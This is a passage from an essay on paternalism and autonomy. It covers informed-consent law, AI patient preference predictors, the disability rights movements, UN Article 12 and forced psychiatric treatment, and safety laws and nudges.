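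The later cases were about what doctors had to tell patients. In *Canterbury*, a surgeon had not told a 19-year-old that a back operation carried about a one percent risk of paralysis. The court let doctors withhold information when disclosing it would itself seriously harm the patient, but not merely because the patient might refuse treatment the doctor thought he needed.

Nadine Montgomery was small and diabetic, which gave her a 9 to 10 percent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her about this risk. The obstetrician thought that serious harm to the baby was unlikely, and that women who heard of the risk would ask for a cesarean section, which she did not consider to be in their interests. The baby suffered severe brain damage. The UK Supreme Court found for Montgomery and abandoned a rule that had largely let the medical profession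 decide how much to tell patients. The leading judgment describes patients as people with rights, and no longer as passive recipients of care.

The courts' language fits the authorship explanation, but the harms they compensated often do not. American courts had occasionally awarded money for unwanted treatment that did no other damage, including $500 for the unauthorized removal of a mole, but by 1982 no reported decision had awarded damages for poor disclosure without a physical injury. Patients usually also had to show that a reasonable person would have refused the treatment if properly informed. The North Carolina Supreme Court objected in 1982 that this test left people with unusual fears or religious beliefs unprotected, although the right to decide was supposed to be theirs. In the mid-1970s several state legislatures, usually at the urging of medical societies, had gone back to letting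 professional custom determine what doctors must disclose. That standard applied in 26 states by 1982, while 9 states used one based on what patients needed to know.

Lawsuits are also a biased sample. They come from patients whose treatment went badly, as the President's Commission points out, so they cannot show how many patients with good results resented having no say.

Because the Commission was not deciding an injured plaintiff's case, it could ask directly why consent mattered. Its first answer was that patients usually know their own aims best. An injured baseball pitcher may prefer regular cortisone to a change of position that would cure his elbow, and doctors cannot tell from their medical training which he should choose. Sixty-four percent of the public and 56 percent of doctors thought that a larger role for patients would improve the quality of care. But the Commission considered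 it more important that respect for a person's worth requires letting that person decide, even if "an expert (or a computer)" could do the job better.

The Commission's endorsement of authorship is unusually direct, and it followed hearings and commissioned research on the subject. Its staff included Allen Buchanan, whose later account of self-determination would have allowed a reformed colonial government to stay. The Commission based its claim on Western ethical traditions and Anglo-American law, so it is uncertain whether people from other traditions would reach the same conclusion.

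### Patients who want information but not the decision

Most patients say they want to know what is wrong with them, but fewer want to make the final decision about treatment. *Not All Patients Want to Participate in Decision Making* (Levinson et al., 2005) reports a national survey of 2,765 American adults. Ninety-six percent wanted their doctors to offer them choices and ask their opinions, but 52 percent preferred to leave the final decision to the doctor.

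In the Commission's survey, 72 percent of the public said they would rather decide jointly with their doctor once they had heard the alternatives. This is compatible with the previous result, because someone can want a real discussion and still want the doctor to make the final decision. Researchers who observed hospital patients for the Commission found that those they interviewed mainly wanted to learn what doctors had chosen for them and why, rather than to choose the best treatment themselves. Only 7 percent of the public told the Commission they were dissatisfied with their doctors' respect for their preferences, although the Commission warned that surveys overstate satisfaction. This evidence shows no popular campaign like those for independence or the vote.

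Patients who leave a decision to a doctor may be delegating it, and the Commission thought they often were. It distinguished patients who know the decision is theirs and hand it over from patients who believe they have no business interfering. The first group can overrule the doctor if they become dissatisfied, and the Commission saw their choice as an exercise of self-determination. Surveys rarely separate the two groups, so Levinson's 52 percent could include many people from either.

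Patients may also care more about deciding how to live than about choosing their treatment. A woman who learns that she has a year to live can decide whether to keep working and whom to visit, and leave the choice of drugs to her oncologist. This would explain why so many people want a full diagnosis but then defer to their doctors on treatment.

Patients seem to have become more interested in taking part in medical decisions. In a 2012 review of 115 studies, Betty Chewning and colleagues found that in 71 percent of the studies from 2000 onward, most patients preferred to share decisions or make them themselves, compared with 50 percent of the earlier studies. The studies differed in the illnesses they covered and the questions patients were asked, so some of the increase may come from those differences. More recently, in a survey by Lymphoma Action, a British charity, only 1 percent of patients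 did not want to be involved in decisions about their care. More than a third wanted to share decisions with their doctor, and a quarter felt confident deciding alone. People who answer a charity's survey are probably more engaged than most patients.

The trend is what one would expect if people came to value making decisions by making them, but many patients have had little of that experience. In 2000 *Clinical Decisionmaking*, a bulletin from the US government's health research agency (AHRQ), reported that patients were fully informed participants in fewer than 10 percent of medical decisions. Patients may also have learned to give the answer that doctors and lawyers now approve of.

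Attitudes toward patient autonomy vary greatly with culture. *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (1995) found that Korean Americans and Mexican Americans were more likely than Black or white Americans to think that the family should make decisions about life support. *Disclosure of cancer diagnosis and prognosis* (Miyata, Tachimori and colleagues, 2004) surveyed voters in Tokyo and found that about 70 percent of those who wanted to hear a cancer diagnosis in full and without delay would still have accepted the doctor's judgment about whether to tell them.

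In some places, professionals now favor openness more than patients do. *Disclosure of gynecological cancer diagnosis* (2026), a study from an Islamic cultural context, found that 99 percent of health workers but 84 percent of patients thought patients should learn their diagnosis. Most of the patients did not favor disclosing a poor prognosis. A doctor who insists on telling such a patient everything for her own good is also being paternalistic.

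### O'Neill on consent and trust

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill doubts that consent procedures have much to do with autonomy. In *Some Limits of Informed Consent* (2003), she points out that people consent to a treatment under a particular description. Somebody who agrees to "a small operation" has not agreed to everything the operation involves or leads to. No form could list all of that, so complete and fully specific consent is an illusion.

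Some doctors had used a similar difficulty to defend telling patients less. Lipkin argued in *On Telling Patients the Truth* that accurate information often cannot reach patients, because they misunderstand how the body works and anxiety makes them hear selectively. O'Neill would rather let patients control how much they hear and let them withdraw their consent later. On her view, consent is meant to assure patients that nobody is deceiving or coercing them, and it protects timid, conventional choices as well as bold ones.

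In *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics* (2002), O'Neill also argues that procedures cannot replace trust. A patient who reads that an operation has a two percent risk of stroke must trust whoever supplied the figure before she can use it. Beecher had similarly thought that, in research, a conscientious and compassionate investigator protected subjects more reliably than consent did.

If O'Neill is right about what consent is for, its spread through medicine supports the distrust explanation more strongly than the courts' talk of self-determination suggests. Her account has more difficulty explaining what is wrong when an honest doctor treats a patient without asking. She can call this coercion, since the doctor imposes the treatment. But if the patient would have chosen the same treatment, it is hard to say what is wrong with imposing it except that the choice belonged to the patient.

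### Predicting what a patient would choose

A proposed tool called the patient preference predictor raises this problem in practice. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026), about a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to decide when important decisions arise. Most people have not written an advance directive, a document stating the treatment they would want. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025) notes that existing directives often do not cover the situation that occurs.

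When a patient cannot decide, someone else, usually a relative, has to decide for them and should choose what the patient would have chosen. This standard is known as substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) divides it into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that the people in charge should act on the answer. A preference predictor can help only with the factual question.

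Relatives are not very good at predicting patients' wishes. Researchers test them by asking patients what they would want in imagined illnesses and asking relatives to guess the answers. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* collects studies of this kind that involved some loss of mental capacity. The median rate of agreement was 71 percent, while guessing at random between treatment and no treatment would be right about half the time. In one study of 50 pairs, relatives were right 67 percent of the time on average, and did considerably better if they had already discussed the subject with the patient.

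The simplest predictor relies on group statistics. Researchers ask many people which treatments they would want in various conditions, and record details such as age and religion. When a patient arrives unconscious, the program looks up what similar people wanted. *Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* (2020) sketches CareDecider, an application of this kind. In the paper's invented example, a patient has described herself as strongly religious, and 97 percent of strongly religious users want life-sustaining treatment whatever the circumstances, so the program predicts that she does too. A more advanced version would learn from past decisions and ask each user the extra questions that best reveal her preferences. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) proposes using a language model with information about the individual patient, such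 as her past writing, instead of broad demographic categories.

William Smucker and colleagues found in 2000 that they could predict elderly patients' choices about as well as the relatives or friends the patients had picked to decide for them, simply by assuming that each patient wanted what most patients wanted. A personalized model might do better, but there is little good evidence on this. All of these tests also compare a guess with what people said while they were well, and nobody can check what an unconscious patient would say now.

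*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) defends the personalized version. It points out that relatives find these decisions very stressful, and that often no option is medically better, so the right choice depends on how the patient would weigh the risks and benefits. In those cases, a more accurate guess would better serve the patient's values.

Critics object that respecting a patient's autonomy takes more than correctly predicting her choice. One objection concerns the evidence a predictor uses. A religious woman may have strong reasons for wanting treatment, but the fact that other religious women want it is not one of them, and she might resent a doctor who relied on it. A model that draws on her own statements largely avoids this problem. Another objection is that a machine cannot appreciate the reasons behind her preferences, even if it predicts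 them correctly. A defender can reply that a relative who does appreciate them could treat the prediction as one piece of evidence and still make the decision. This reply works only if the relative is willing to overrule the machine.

Suppose the predictor never makes a mistake, and the patient is awake and able to decide. If only the right answer mattered, the hospital could skip the conversation and give her whatever the program predicted she would choose. The President's Commission considered almost the same case, with a doctor in place of the program. It concluded that the patient should decide even if the doctor could show that he would identify her choice correctly, partly to protect her from "arbitrary, albeit often well-meaning, domination by others". That reason rests on distrust, and a perfect predictor under strict controls would weaken it. But the Commission also thought that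 deciding without her would fail to respect her as a person, and greater accuracy would not change that.

Nobody can offer an unconscious patient the decision. She could have authorized a predictor in advance to decide for her, but she could revoke that delegation only while she remained capable. The Commission compared such arrangements to Odysseus ordering his crew to keep him tied to the mast whatever he said later.

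Many patients would rather have others decide for them, even when they could leave instructions. In 2000, Christina Puchalski and colleagues reported on two groups of American hospital patients, one very old and the other seriously ill. They asked whether, if the patients lost capacity, doctors should follow their stated wishes about resuscitation or let family and physician decide. About 71 percent of the first group and 78 percent of the second chose family and physician. These patients put other concerns ahead of deciding for themselves or having their earlier answers followed. They may have trusted their family and physician, or wanted to spare their families from carrying out instructions that felt wrong. They may also have expected a daughter at the bedside to notice things that nobody could have foreseen when filling out a form years earlier.

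## Disability rights and decisions made in a person's best interests

Informed consent protects only patients whom the law regards as able to decide. For other adults, the law has long relied on substituted decision-making, in which a guardian, court or doctor decides for them, usually according to their "best interests". A guardian with full powers could decide where a person lived, whether she married and how she spent her money. The disability rights movement began by opposing the institutions where many such people lived. By 2014 a United Nations committee was calling for an end to substituted decision-making itself.

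### Willowbrook

New York State built Willowbrook State School, on Staten Island, for about 4,000 people with intellectual disabilities. By 1965 it held more than 6,000, and Senator Robert Kennedy compared it to a snake pit. In January 1972 Michael Wilkins, a doctor whom the school had just dismissed, let the television reporter Geraldo Rivera into a ward. Rivera filmed naked children lying on the floor in their own waste, and reported that one attendant was looking after about fifty of them. Researchers had also been infecting newly admitted children with hepatitis since the 1950s, in one of the studies Beecher criticized in 1966. Parents sued the state, which agreed in 1975 to move most residents into small homes in the community, and Willowbrook closed in 1987.

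Almost everything Rivera's film showed was cruelty or neglect. A humane and well-staffed institution would have fixed those problems even if its staff had kept making every decision for the residents. The lawsuit was also largely the work of parents and lawyers, and few people recorded what the residents wanted.

Bernard Carabello had cerebral palsy, which made his speech hard to follow, and doctors wrongly concluded that he had an intellectual disability. He spent 18 years at Willowbrook, described it in Rivera's film and later became an advocate for disabled people. Both neglect and the mistaken judgment of the experts who controlled his life had harmed him.

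### The independent living movement

California's rehabilitation agency made the same kind of error about Ed Roberts, whom polio had paralyzed as a teenager. In the early 1960s it at first refused to pay for his university education because it thought he would never be able to work. He went to Berkeley anyway, sleeping in an iron lung in the campus hospital. In 1972 disabled people in Berkeley founded the Center for Independent Living, which Roberts soon led, to help people find attendants and housing so that they could stay out of institutions. In 1975 the governor put Roberts in charge of the same rehabilitation agency.

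The movement also changed what "independent" meant. Rehabilitation professionals had measured independence by how much people could do without help. Roberts and his colleagues thought that a woman who needed someone to dress her was independent if she decided when to get up and what to wear.

British activists made similar demands from inside institutions. Paul Hunt lived at Le Court, a Hampshire home belonging to Leonard Cheshire's charity. In UPIAS's *Disability Challenge*, Hunt recalls how residents won the freedom to choose their own bedtimes, drink alcohol, have relationships without interference and leave the building without telling anyone. In 1962, some residents who were struggling to keep these freedoms and get a say in management asked the researchers Eric Miller and Geraldine Gwynne for help. The pair later visited 22 institutions. They compared entering one to "social death",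 but most of their recommendations were about helping staff run such places better, and Hunt felt betrayed.

The dispute over bedtimes fits every explanation. Staff may have set early bedtimes for their own convenience, an adult usually knows when he is tired, sending him to bed treats him like a child, and he may simply want to run his own evening. Hunt's quarrel with the researchers is more informative because he was rejecting an attempt to make the institution kinder. But he also had practical reasons, since he thought new technology and housing schemes, such as Sweden's Fokus flats, had made institutions unnecessary. He was therefore comparing a better-run home with life outside an institution, which he expected to be better still.

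Hunt helped found the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation (UPIAS) in the early 1970s. The full policy statement in its *Constitution of the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation* condemned the cruelty and "petty humiliation" of institutional life. The summary in its *Aims and Policy Statement* acknowledged that some staff had made real efforts and that segregated facilities had once been progress, but it rejected the tradition of letting "doctors and other experts" decide what disabled people needed.

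In November 1975 the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation (UPIAS) met the Disability Alliance, a coalition of organizations campaigning for higher incomes for disabled people. Their *Fundamental Principles of Disability* (1976) records the discussion. UPIAS distinguished impairment, such as a missing limb, from disability, which society adds by excluding people with impairments from work, transport and housing. This view became known as the social model of disability. Both organizations agreed that disabled people should take control of their own lives, with advice and help from others, and that professionals should promote that control.

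UPIAS and the Alliance disagreed about the use of experts. Vic Finkelstein of UPIAS said that organizing experts to speak for disabled people could only "entrench" their disability. His colleagues later complained that about 30 experts had drawn up the Alliance's income proposals before it had a constitution or had got disabled people involved. Peter Townsend, speaking for the Alliance, answered that it had originally used experts to lend dignity to its correspondence with the prime minister.

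The Alliance was neither cruel nor selfish, and UPIAS welcomed any money the Alliance could win. UPIAS objected mainly to the exclusion of disabled people from decisions, so this exchange is better evidence for authorship than anything at Willowbrook. But its members also argued that expert campaigning had already failed and had left ordinary members passive. UPIAS let able-bodied supporters join but not vote, so that disabled members could develop their own "powers of decision, organisation and action". Mill had objected to the good despot for a similar reason, and a person can share his worry about passivity without valuing authorship for its own sake.

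### Deaf President Now

Gallaudet University, a school for deaf students in Washington, D.C., had never had a deaf president in its 124 years. In March 1988 its trustees chose Elisabeth Zinser, a hearing administrator from North Carolina. The other two finalists were deaf. Harvey Corson ran a school for the deaf, and I. King Jordan was a dean at Gallaudet. According to the university's history of the protest, students shut down the campus with the support of many alumni and staff. They demanded a deaf president, a deaf majority on the board, no reprisals and the resignation of the board's chair, Jane Spilman. They won all four demands within a week, and Jordan became president.

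The organizers' flyer for a rally on March 1, reproduced in Gallaudet University's *Promotional Flyer for the March 1, 1988, Rally* (1988), supports the competence explanation. In it, they denied that Gallaudet's leaders were callous and blamed "a lack of awareness". They pointed out that some longstanding teachers could not sign well, which deprived students of a good education, and that only 4 of the 21 trustees were deaf. They wrote that a deaf president with the same experiences and needs would make people better informed.

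The students also felt insulted. Another flyer listed the first Catholic president of Notre Dame, the first woman to lead Wellesley and the first Black president of Howard, and said that Gallaudet's presidency now belonged to a deaf person. On the night of the decision, Spilman reportedly said that deaf people were "not ready to function in a hearing world". Gallaudet University's *Profile of Jane Bassett Spilman* notes that she denied it and that many people thought her interpreter had misunderstood. British Deaf News reports that Zinser said on television that a deaf person would be president "one day", and the students answered with a banner asking why it could not be March 10, 1988. Like the colonies that backed Resolution 1514, they no longer accepted unreadiness as a reason to wait.

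A hearing president who signed fluently and hired better teachers would have addressed the complaints about education, but not the complaint about status. Gallaudet University quotes a faculty member who wanted a deaf president to prove that deaf people could lead themselves. The protest is therefore good evidence for the equal-status explanation. The protesters were also rejecting a choice made by an institution that existed to help them.

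It is less clear that the students wanted authorship. They did not ask to elect the president, and they would have had little more power over Jordan than over Zinser. They did want deaf people to control the board, so they may have hoped for authorship as a community. In 2006, when a board with a deaf majority chose Jane Fernandes, who was deaf, students and faculty protested again, and the board withdrew the appointment. Many objected to how the board had conducted the search, which suggests they wanted a say in the decision as well as a leader like themselves. Others thought Fernandes would lead badly.

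### Article 12 and the end of "best interests"

Hunt, Roberts and the Gallaudet students could all say clearly what they wanted. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, made a similar claim for people whose ability to decide is in doubt. Under Article 12, disabled people have "legal capacity" on an equal basis with others in all areas of life. Legal capacity is the power to hold rights, such as ownership of a house, and to act on them, such as by selling the house. It differs from mental capacity, which is a person's skill at making decisions. Governments must give disabled people access to the support they need to use their legal capacity.

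In *General Comment No. 1* (2014), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the treaty, interpreted it to mean that poor decision-making skills never justify taking away someone's legal capacity. This rules out even the kind of test used in England, where a court asks whether a person can understand and weigh the information relevant to a particular decision. The Committee objected that such tests discriminate against disabled people and assume that an assessor can know how another person's mind works. Under its reading, governments must provide supported decision-making, in which the person decides with help to understand the choice and express it, and must abolish substituted decision-making rather than keep it alongside.

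The Committee also replaced the "best interests" standard for adults with respect for their "will and preferences". If nobody can determine these after significant efforts, others should act on the "best interpretation" of them.

In 2018 the Committee widened the ban by correcting one word of *General Comment No. 1*. The 2014 text described substituted decision-making by three features: it removes a person's legal capacity, even for one decision; someone else can appoint the decision-maker against the person's will; and decisions follow the person's supposed best interests. These were joined with "and", so a system that lacked one of them arguably fell outside the ban, until the correction changed "and" to "or". A court-appointed representative who follows a woman's wishes now counts as a substitute decision-maker if the court can appoint him against her will.

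Critics doubt that the treaty requires so much. *Article 12* of the United Nations treaty calls for safeguards to ensure that measures are proportional, apply for "the shortest time possible" and are regularly and independently reviewed. It would be odd to limit how long someone may receive help she has chosen, so these words seem to allow some measures she hasn't chosen. Canada ratified the treaty with a reservation that lets it keep substituted decision-making in appropriate circumstances.

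Most of the reasoning in *General Comment No. 1* concerns equality. The Committee compares disabled people to married women, who were once denied legal capacity, and it accepts limits that apply to everyone, such as those that follow bankruptcy. But it also says that protection from manipulation must respect the right "to take risks and make mistakes". Someone who cared only about results would find that hard to accept. This requirement fits authorship, the idea that people should direct their own lives, but it also fits equal status, since the law lets other adults make foolish decisions without a hearing.

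### How supported decision-making works

Suppose Marcos, who has Down syndrome and lives with his parents, wants to rent an apartment with a friend. He asks his cousin Elena to support him, and they sign an agreement that allows her to help him with housing and money, but not with medical decisions. In some countries, a notary must witness the agreement.

Elena finds out the rent and bills and shows Marcos how much of his income would be left each month. They visit the apartment and talk about what he would do if his friend moved out. She can tell him she thinks the apartment is too expensive, but he decides. If the landlord can't follow Marcos's speech, Elena repeats what he has said. Marcos then signs the lease himself, and it binds him and the landlord as any other lease would.

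The Committee also says that the landlord must be able to check that Elena is Marcos's supporter, that other people must be able to challenge her if they think she is ignoring his wishes, and that Marcos can dismiss her at any time. It warns about supporters who use threats, deception or manipulation, but subtler influence is harder to police. If Elena wants Marcos to stay with his parents, she can dwell on the bills and not mention the bus stop outside, and he may never know that she has steered him.

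Peru, Colombia and Spain have rewritten their laws along these lines. Spain's reform, which took effect on 3 September 2021, ended guardianship for adults and court rulings declaring them incapable. Judges can still appoint a *curador*, who normally assists a person and acts for them only in exceptional cases. In those cases, the *curador* should consider the person's life history, beliefs and values, and try to make the decision the person would have made. The law also gives more recognition to relatives who already help informally, so that fewer families have to go to court.

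The Spanish Supreme Court had to interpret the reform within a week of its taking effect. A man in Asturias with a hoarding disorder was filling his home with garbage and refused help. The court appointed a *curador* over his objections, with power to have the home cleaned and to arrange medical care. The judges thought his disorder prevented him from seeing how far his life had deteriorated, and said that leaving him alone out of respect for his refusal would be a "social cruelty". By the Committee's amended definition, this looks like substituted decision-making, though his neighbors' interests were another possible reason to intervene. The next month, the same court upheld an elderly woman's notarized choice of which of her children should support her, after a lower court had set it aside.

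The Spanish reform has given people's wishes more weight in law, but judges still override a refusal when they think an illness caused it and the consequences are bad enough.

### Refusing treatment in a psychiatric crisis

*General Comment No. 1* is most controversial on psychiatry. The Committee calls on governments to abolish laws that allow forced treatment, and says they must respect disabled people's decisions even in a crisis. Most countries still allow forced treatment, and some American states have recently made it easier to impose.

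A woman who has recovered from psychosis several times on the same drug might, during another episode, become convinced that the drug is poison and stop eating because she thinks her food is poisoned too. Her mistake is the reverse of the one in Bentham's Bulldog's example of the poisoned drink. Idealized reflection would correct her mistake, so it probably favors treating her.

Freeman, Kolappa and colleagues (2015), in *Reversing hard won victories in the name of human rights*, argue that the Committee's interpretation threatens other rights of people with mental disabilities, including the rights to health, liberty, access to justice and life. They warn that someone who is suicidal may die before she can reconsider, that someone who breaks the law while psychotic may go to prison if courts can no longer send him to a hospital, and that stigma could get worse. The World Psychiatric Association,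 which cites their paper, points out that people with severe mental disorders may pose a substantial risk to themselves or others, and that the law generally allows hospitals to admit them without consent.

The Committee replies partly that forced treatment has been shown to be ineffective, and that people who have been through it report deep pain and trauma. The evidence is more mixed. Tom Burns and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 336 patients leaving English psychiatric hospitals either to a community treatment order, which let doctors recall them if they did not comply, or to a much shorter period of supervised leave. Within a year, 36 percent of each group were back in the hospital. This is good evidence against long periods of compulsion after discharge, but the trial did not test what would happen to a starving patient if nobody could treat her during the crisis.

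A second reply appeals to equality. The law lets a cancer patient refuse chemotherapy for reasons his doctors think absurd, so someone with a psychiatric diagnosis should have the same freedom. Supporters of Freeman and colleagues can answer that the cancer patient is acting on his own values, whereas the woman's refusal comes from an illness she would gladly be rid of. The psychiatrist George Szmukler has suggested that "will" should mean a person's settled values and "preferences" what she wants at the moment. When the two conflict, he would give priority to her will. That would allow the woman's doctors to treat her while claiming to follow Article 12, but somebody else would have to decide which of her wishes are settled.

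The woman could reduce this problem by writing instructions while she is well. She might ask for the drug even if she later refuses it, or for a quiet crisis house instead of a hospital. The Committee supports such plans and says that the person who writes one should decide when it takes effect. It is less clear what doctors should do if she tears up the document during her next episode.

In 2014 the Committee insisted that Article 12 applied immediately. Davidson's *A Key, Not a Straitjacket* (2020) accepts the Committee's goal but not its timetable. Davidson argues that mental health laws discriminate but also protect patients' rights, so repealing them before alternatives exist could leave people worse off. The paper proposes interim laws with fixed deadlines for ending coercion, and asks the Committee to permit gradual change, even if reluctantly.

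Patients' later opinions are better evidence than most of what people want on reflection. Stefan Priebe and colleagues (2010) followed people who had been admitted to hospitals in 11 European countries against their will. After three months, the share who thought their admission had been right ranged from 46 to 86 percent across countries. Many people therefore endorsed an act of paternalism in retrospect, but a large minority did not. The people whom researchers could not reach again may have been angrier, and some who agreed may have adopted the hospital's view of what had happened.

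### When nobody can tell what a person wants

Support works best for someone who can express a preference once others have explained the choice. The hardest case for the Committee is a person with a profound intellectual disability who has never used language. Her family may know that she likes music and hates crowded rooms, and they can arrange her days accordingly. But she has never had a view about surgery or about where her money should go, so others have none to follow.

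Joseph Saikewicz was 67, had leukemia, and had spent most of his life in Massachusetts institutions. Experts estimated his mental age at under three. Chemotherapy offered a 30 to 50 percent chance of remission, which would probably last between 2 and 13 months. The drugs would make him very sick, and staff would have had to restrain him without being able to explain why. The state's highest court tried to work out what Saikewicz himself would choose if he could briefly understand his situation, including the fact that he would not understand the treatment. In 1977 it approved the decision to withhold chemotherapy.

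John Storar, a 52-year-old New Yorker with bladder cancer, had an even lower estimated mental age. He disliked the blood transfusions keeping him alive, and his mother wanted them to stop. In 1981, New York's highest court ruled that the transfusions should have continued. The judges treated Storar as they would have treated a small child. They refused to ask what he would want if he were competent, and quoted an expert who compared the question to asking whether it would be winter "if it snowed all summer".

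The New York judges were right that it is hard to say what Storar would choose if he could understand cancer. He would have had a different life and different values, and there may be no fact about what he would choose. Carlsmith's worry about indeterminacy fully applies here. The "best interpretation" of such a person's will has to rely on what comforts or distresses him, and on a judgment about how much distress a few more months of life are worth. A conscientious guardian applying the old "best interests" standard would consider the same things.

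Supporters of the Committee can say that its standard still makes a practical difference, because it obliges people to look for preferences before deciding that there are none. Willowbrook's doctors had failed to look properly in Carabello's case. Mill argued that marriage law should guard against bad husbands because nobody could identify them in advance. Similarly, a rule that treats nobody as incapable protects people whom experts wrongly judge incapable. But this argument rests on distrust and competence, and it gives no reason to think that Saikewicz lost anything he could have valued when others decided for him.

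Authorship is not a reason to abolish all decisions by others either, because even a good guess about what Saikewicz would choose does not make him the author of the decision. The best case for treating him as a legal equal is the argument from status, that he should not count as less of a person even if he never notices the difference.

### Cash and Counseling

Cash and Counseling gave disabled people who can make decisions a rare chance to test their judgment against a professional's in a randomized trial. It began enrolling people in Arkansas in 1998 and later in New Jersey and Florida. Participants already qualified for help with everyday tasks such as bathing and dressing under Medicaid, the American public insurance program for people with low incomes. About 6,600 people volunteered, including older people, younger disabled adults and, in Florida, about 1,000 children.

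Researchers assigned roughly half of the participants to the usual system, in which an agency chose the workers and the schedule. The others could take a monthly allowance based on what Medicaid would have spent on their care. They could use it to hire people they knew, including most relatives, or to buy equipment and adapt their homes. Counselors helped them plan, and bookkeepers handled wages and taxes. People who took the allowance could name a representative to manage it, as parents did for the children, and could return to agency care.

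Barbara Carlson, Leslie Foster and colleagues (2007) compared the groups about nine months later. In nearly every state and age group, people who had been offered the allowance were more satisfied with their care and had fewer unmet needs. They were no more likely to suffer the injuries and health problems, such as falls and bedsores, that critics had feared. Older people in Florida were the exception on satisfaction and unmet needs, because few of those offered the allowance had received it.

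The trials are strong evidence that disabled people, helped by their families, could manage their care at least as well as the agencies did, which is what the competence explanation predicts. A woman who knows she needs help at six in the morning, when her niece is free, will make better use of the money than an agency that sends a stranger at nine. She may be delighted because she is clean and dressed in time for work, and not care that she organized the help herself.

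More care may explain part of the difference. In Arkansas, Medicaid spent about twice as much on personal care for the allowance group in the first year, mainly because many people in the other group got no paid help and the rest got less than the state had approved. A reliable agency might have closed much of the gap. Most people who hired workers chose family members, which also complicates the comparison. Someone may be happier because her daughter now gets paid, or because she trusts her daughter more than a stranger.

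If people value making their own decisions apart from the results, a participant should still prefer to arrange her own care when an agency offers the same helper, hours and equipment she would have chosen. The trials did not measure this preference. Better results could not explain it, though a fear that the agency might later change the arrangement could. Everyone in Cash and Counseling had also volunteered for a program that might give them control of a budget, so their satisfaction does not show how many other disabled people would rather leave the arrangements to someone else.

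## Paternalism that persisted or returned

Independence movements, suffragists, patients' advocates and disability activists won much of what they wanted, which is partly why people remember them. Their successes alone don't show that paternalism as a whole declined, because a list of successful liberation movements would show liberation either way.

Such a list would contain only successes whether or not paternalism had generally declined, so even a long one is no evidence of a general decline. Huemer's claim of a consistent liberal trend may have the same problem. The selection is less of a problem when the cases are used as evidence about motives. UPIAS, for example, recorded its reasons for objecting to experts, and those reasons are informative even if UPIAS was unusual.

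A fairer test would be to trace what became of every form of benevolent rule that existed in 1820, but this would still miss later forms, such as seat belt laws. A more practical check is to look at kinds of paternalism that a supporter of the argument from history would not have chosen as examples.

### Children

Parents decide where their children live and whether they have an operation, and states make children go to school. Some of this control grew while other forms of paternalism declined. England and Wales made schooling compulsory in 1880, between the reforms of 1867 and 1884 that gave many working men the vote. The usual justification is that children judge their own interests worse than adults would, and hardly anyone disputes this for young children. The law sometimes lets more capable children decide for themselves. In the *Gillick* case of 1985, the House of Lords held that a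 girl under 16 could consent to medical treatment, including contraception, if she understood it well enough.

Australia has extended paternalism toward teenagers. Since 10 December 2025, ten large platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, have had to take "reasonable steps" to stop Australians under 16 from holding accounts. Parents cannot exempt their children. Companies that break the law risk fines of tens of millions of Australian dollars, but children and parents face no penalty. Turnbull reports in *Teens launch High Court challenge to Australia’s social media ban* that most Australian adults support the restriction.

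Many children have kept their accounts anyway. eSafety, the Australian regulator, found that the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4 percent before the law took effect to 42.1 percent three months later. About half of the teenagers still using the apps said the platforms had never checked their age, according to The Next Web's *Most Australian teens are still on social media*. The government plans to sue Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations* (Hutchinson, 2026).

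In November 2026 the High Court heard challenges to the law from Reddit and a rights group called the Digital Freedom Project, but it has not yet ruled. Government lawyers told the judges that the law protects developing brains from seven risks, including addictive use, poor sleep and depression (Biometric Update, *Australia's High Court weighs free speech challenge to social media age law*). The challengers argue that the law restricts political communication, which Australia's constitution implicitly protects. *Free Speech Standards and Social Media Age Restrictions* (Beirne and Watson, 2025) explains that this protection limits Parliament's power and does not give individuals a right to free speech. The ruling is therefore unlikely to settle whether 15-year-olds can judge their own interests.

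Two 15-year-olds were among the original plaintiffs, but they were removed from the case because they might have had to pay its costs. One of them, Noah Jones, told reporters that the government wanted more control over what future voters see, which is a complaint about distrust. His mother also feared social media, but she wanted him to learn to recognize its dangers, much as Mill thought that people learn public business by taking part in it. Boston 25 News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* includes both remarks, along with the communications minister's reply that children have a right to be free from harm.

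By the time of the hearing Jones had turned 16, so the restriction no longer applied to him. Nearly everyone escapes this kind of paternalism by growing up, and Kolodny considers a brief hierarchy less objectionable than a lasting one. The voters who support restrictions on children also once lived under such restrictions themselves. Their support is therefore better evidence of considered approval than Victorian husbands' support for the marriage laws, since no husband had ever been a wife. However, adults now also benefit from children's obedience.

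### Safety laws and the case for coercion

In 1970 the Australian state of Victoria became one of the first places to require people to wear seat belts. Britain did the same for front seats in 1983, and New York followed in 1984. American doctors had only recently stopped concealing cancer from their patients, so the same societies were giving up one kind of paternalism and adopting another. Supporters of seat-belt laws mainly wanted to save the lives of the people required to wear the belts. The laws are not purely paternalistic, though, because an unbelted passenger can injure the person in front, and other people help pay for hospital care.

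Motorcycle helmet laws had a different history in the United States. In 1966 Congress threatened to withhold highway money from states without them, and by 1975 all but three states required every rider to wear a helmet. Riders' groups campaigned against the laws, and Congress dropped the threat in 1976. Within about four years more than half the states had repealed or weakened their laws, and motorcyclist deaths rose. Fewer than 20 states now require all riders to wear helmets.

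Some riders denied that helmets helped. Others accepted the danger and thought the choice was theirs, which points toward authorship. But a rider who loves the wind in his hair may simply think legislators have misjudged what is good for him.

While legislators were passing safety laws, psychologists were collecting evidence that people misjudge risks, put off decisions and give in to temptation. Economist Richard Thaler and legal scholar Cass Sunstein drew on this research in *Nudge* (2008). They argued that whoever designs a form or a cafeteria influences what people choose, and might as well do so for the better. A nudge changes behavior without forbidding any option or making it much more expensive. For example, an employer can enroll workers in a pension plan and let them opt out. At one American company that did this, 86 percent of new employees took part, compared with 49 percent of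 similar employees who had to sign up themselves.

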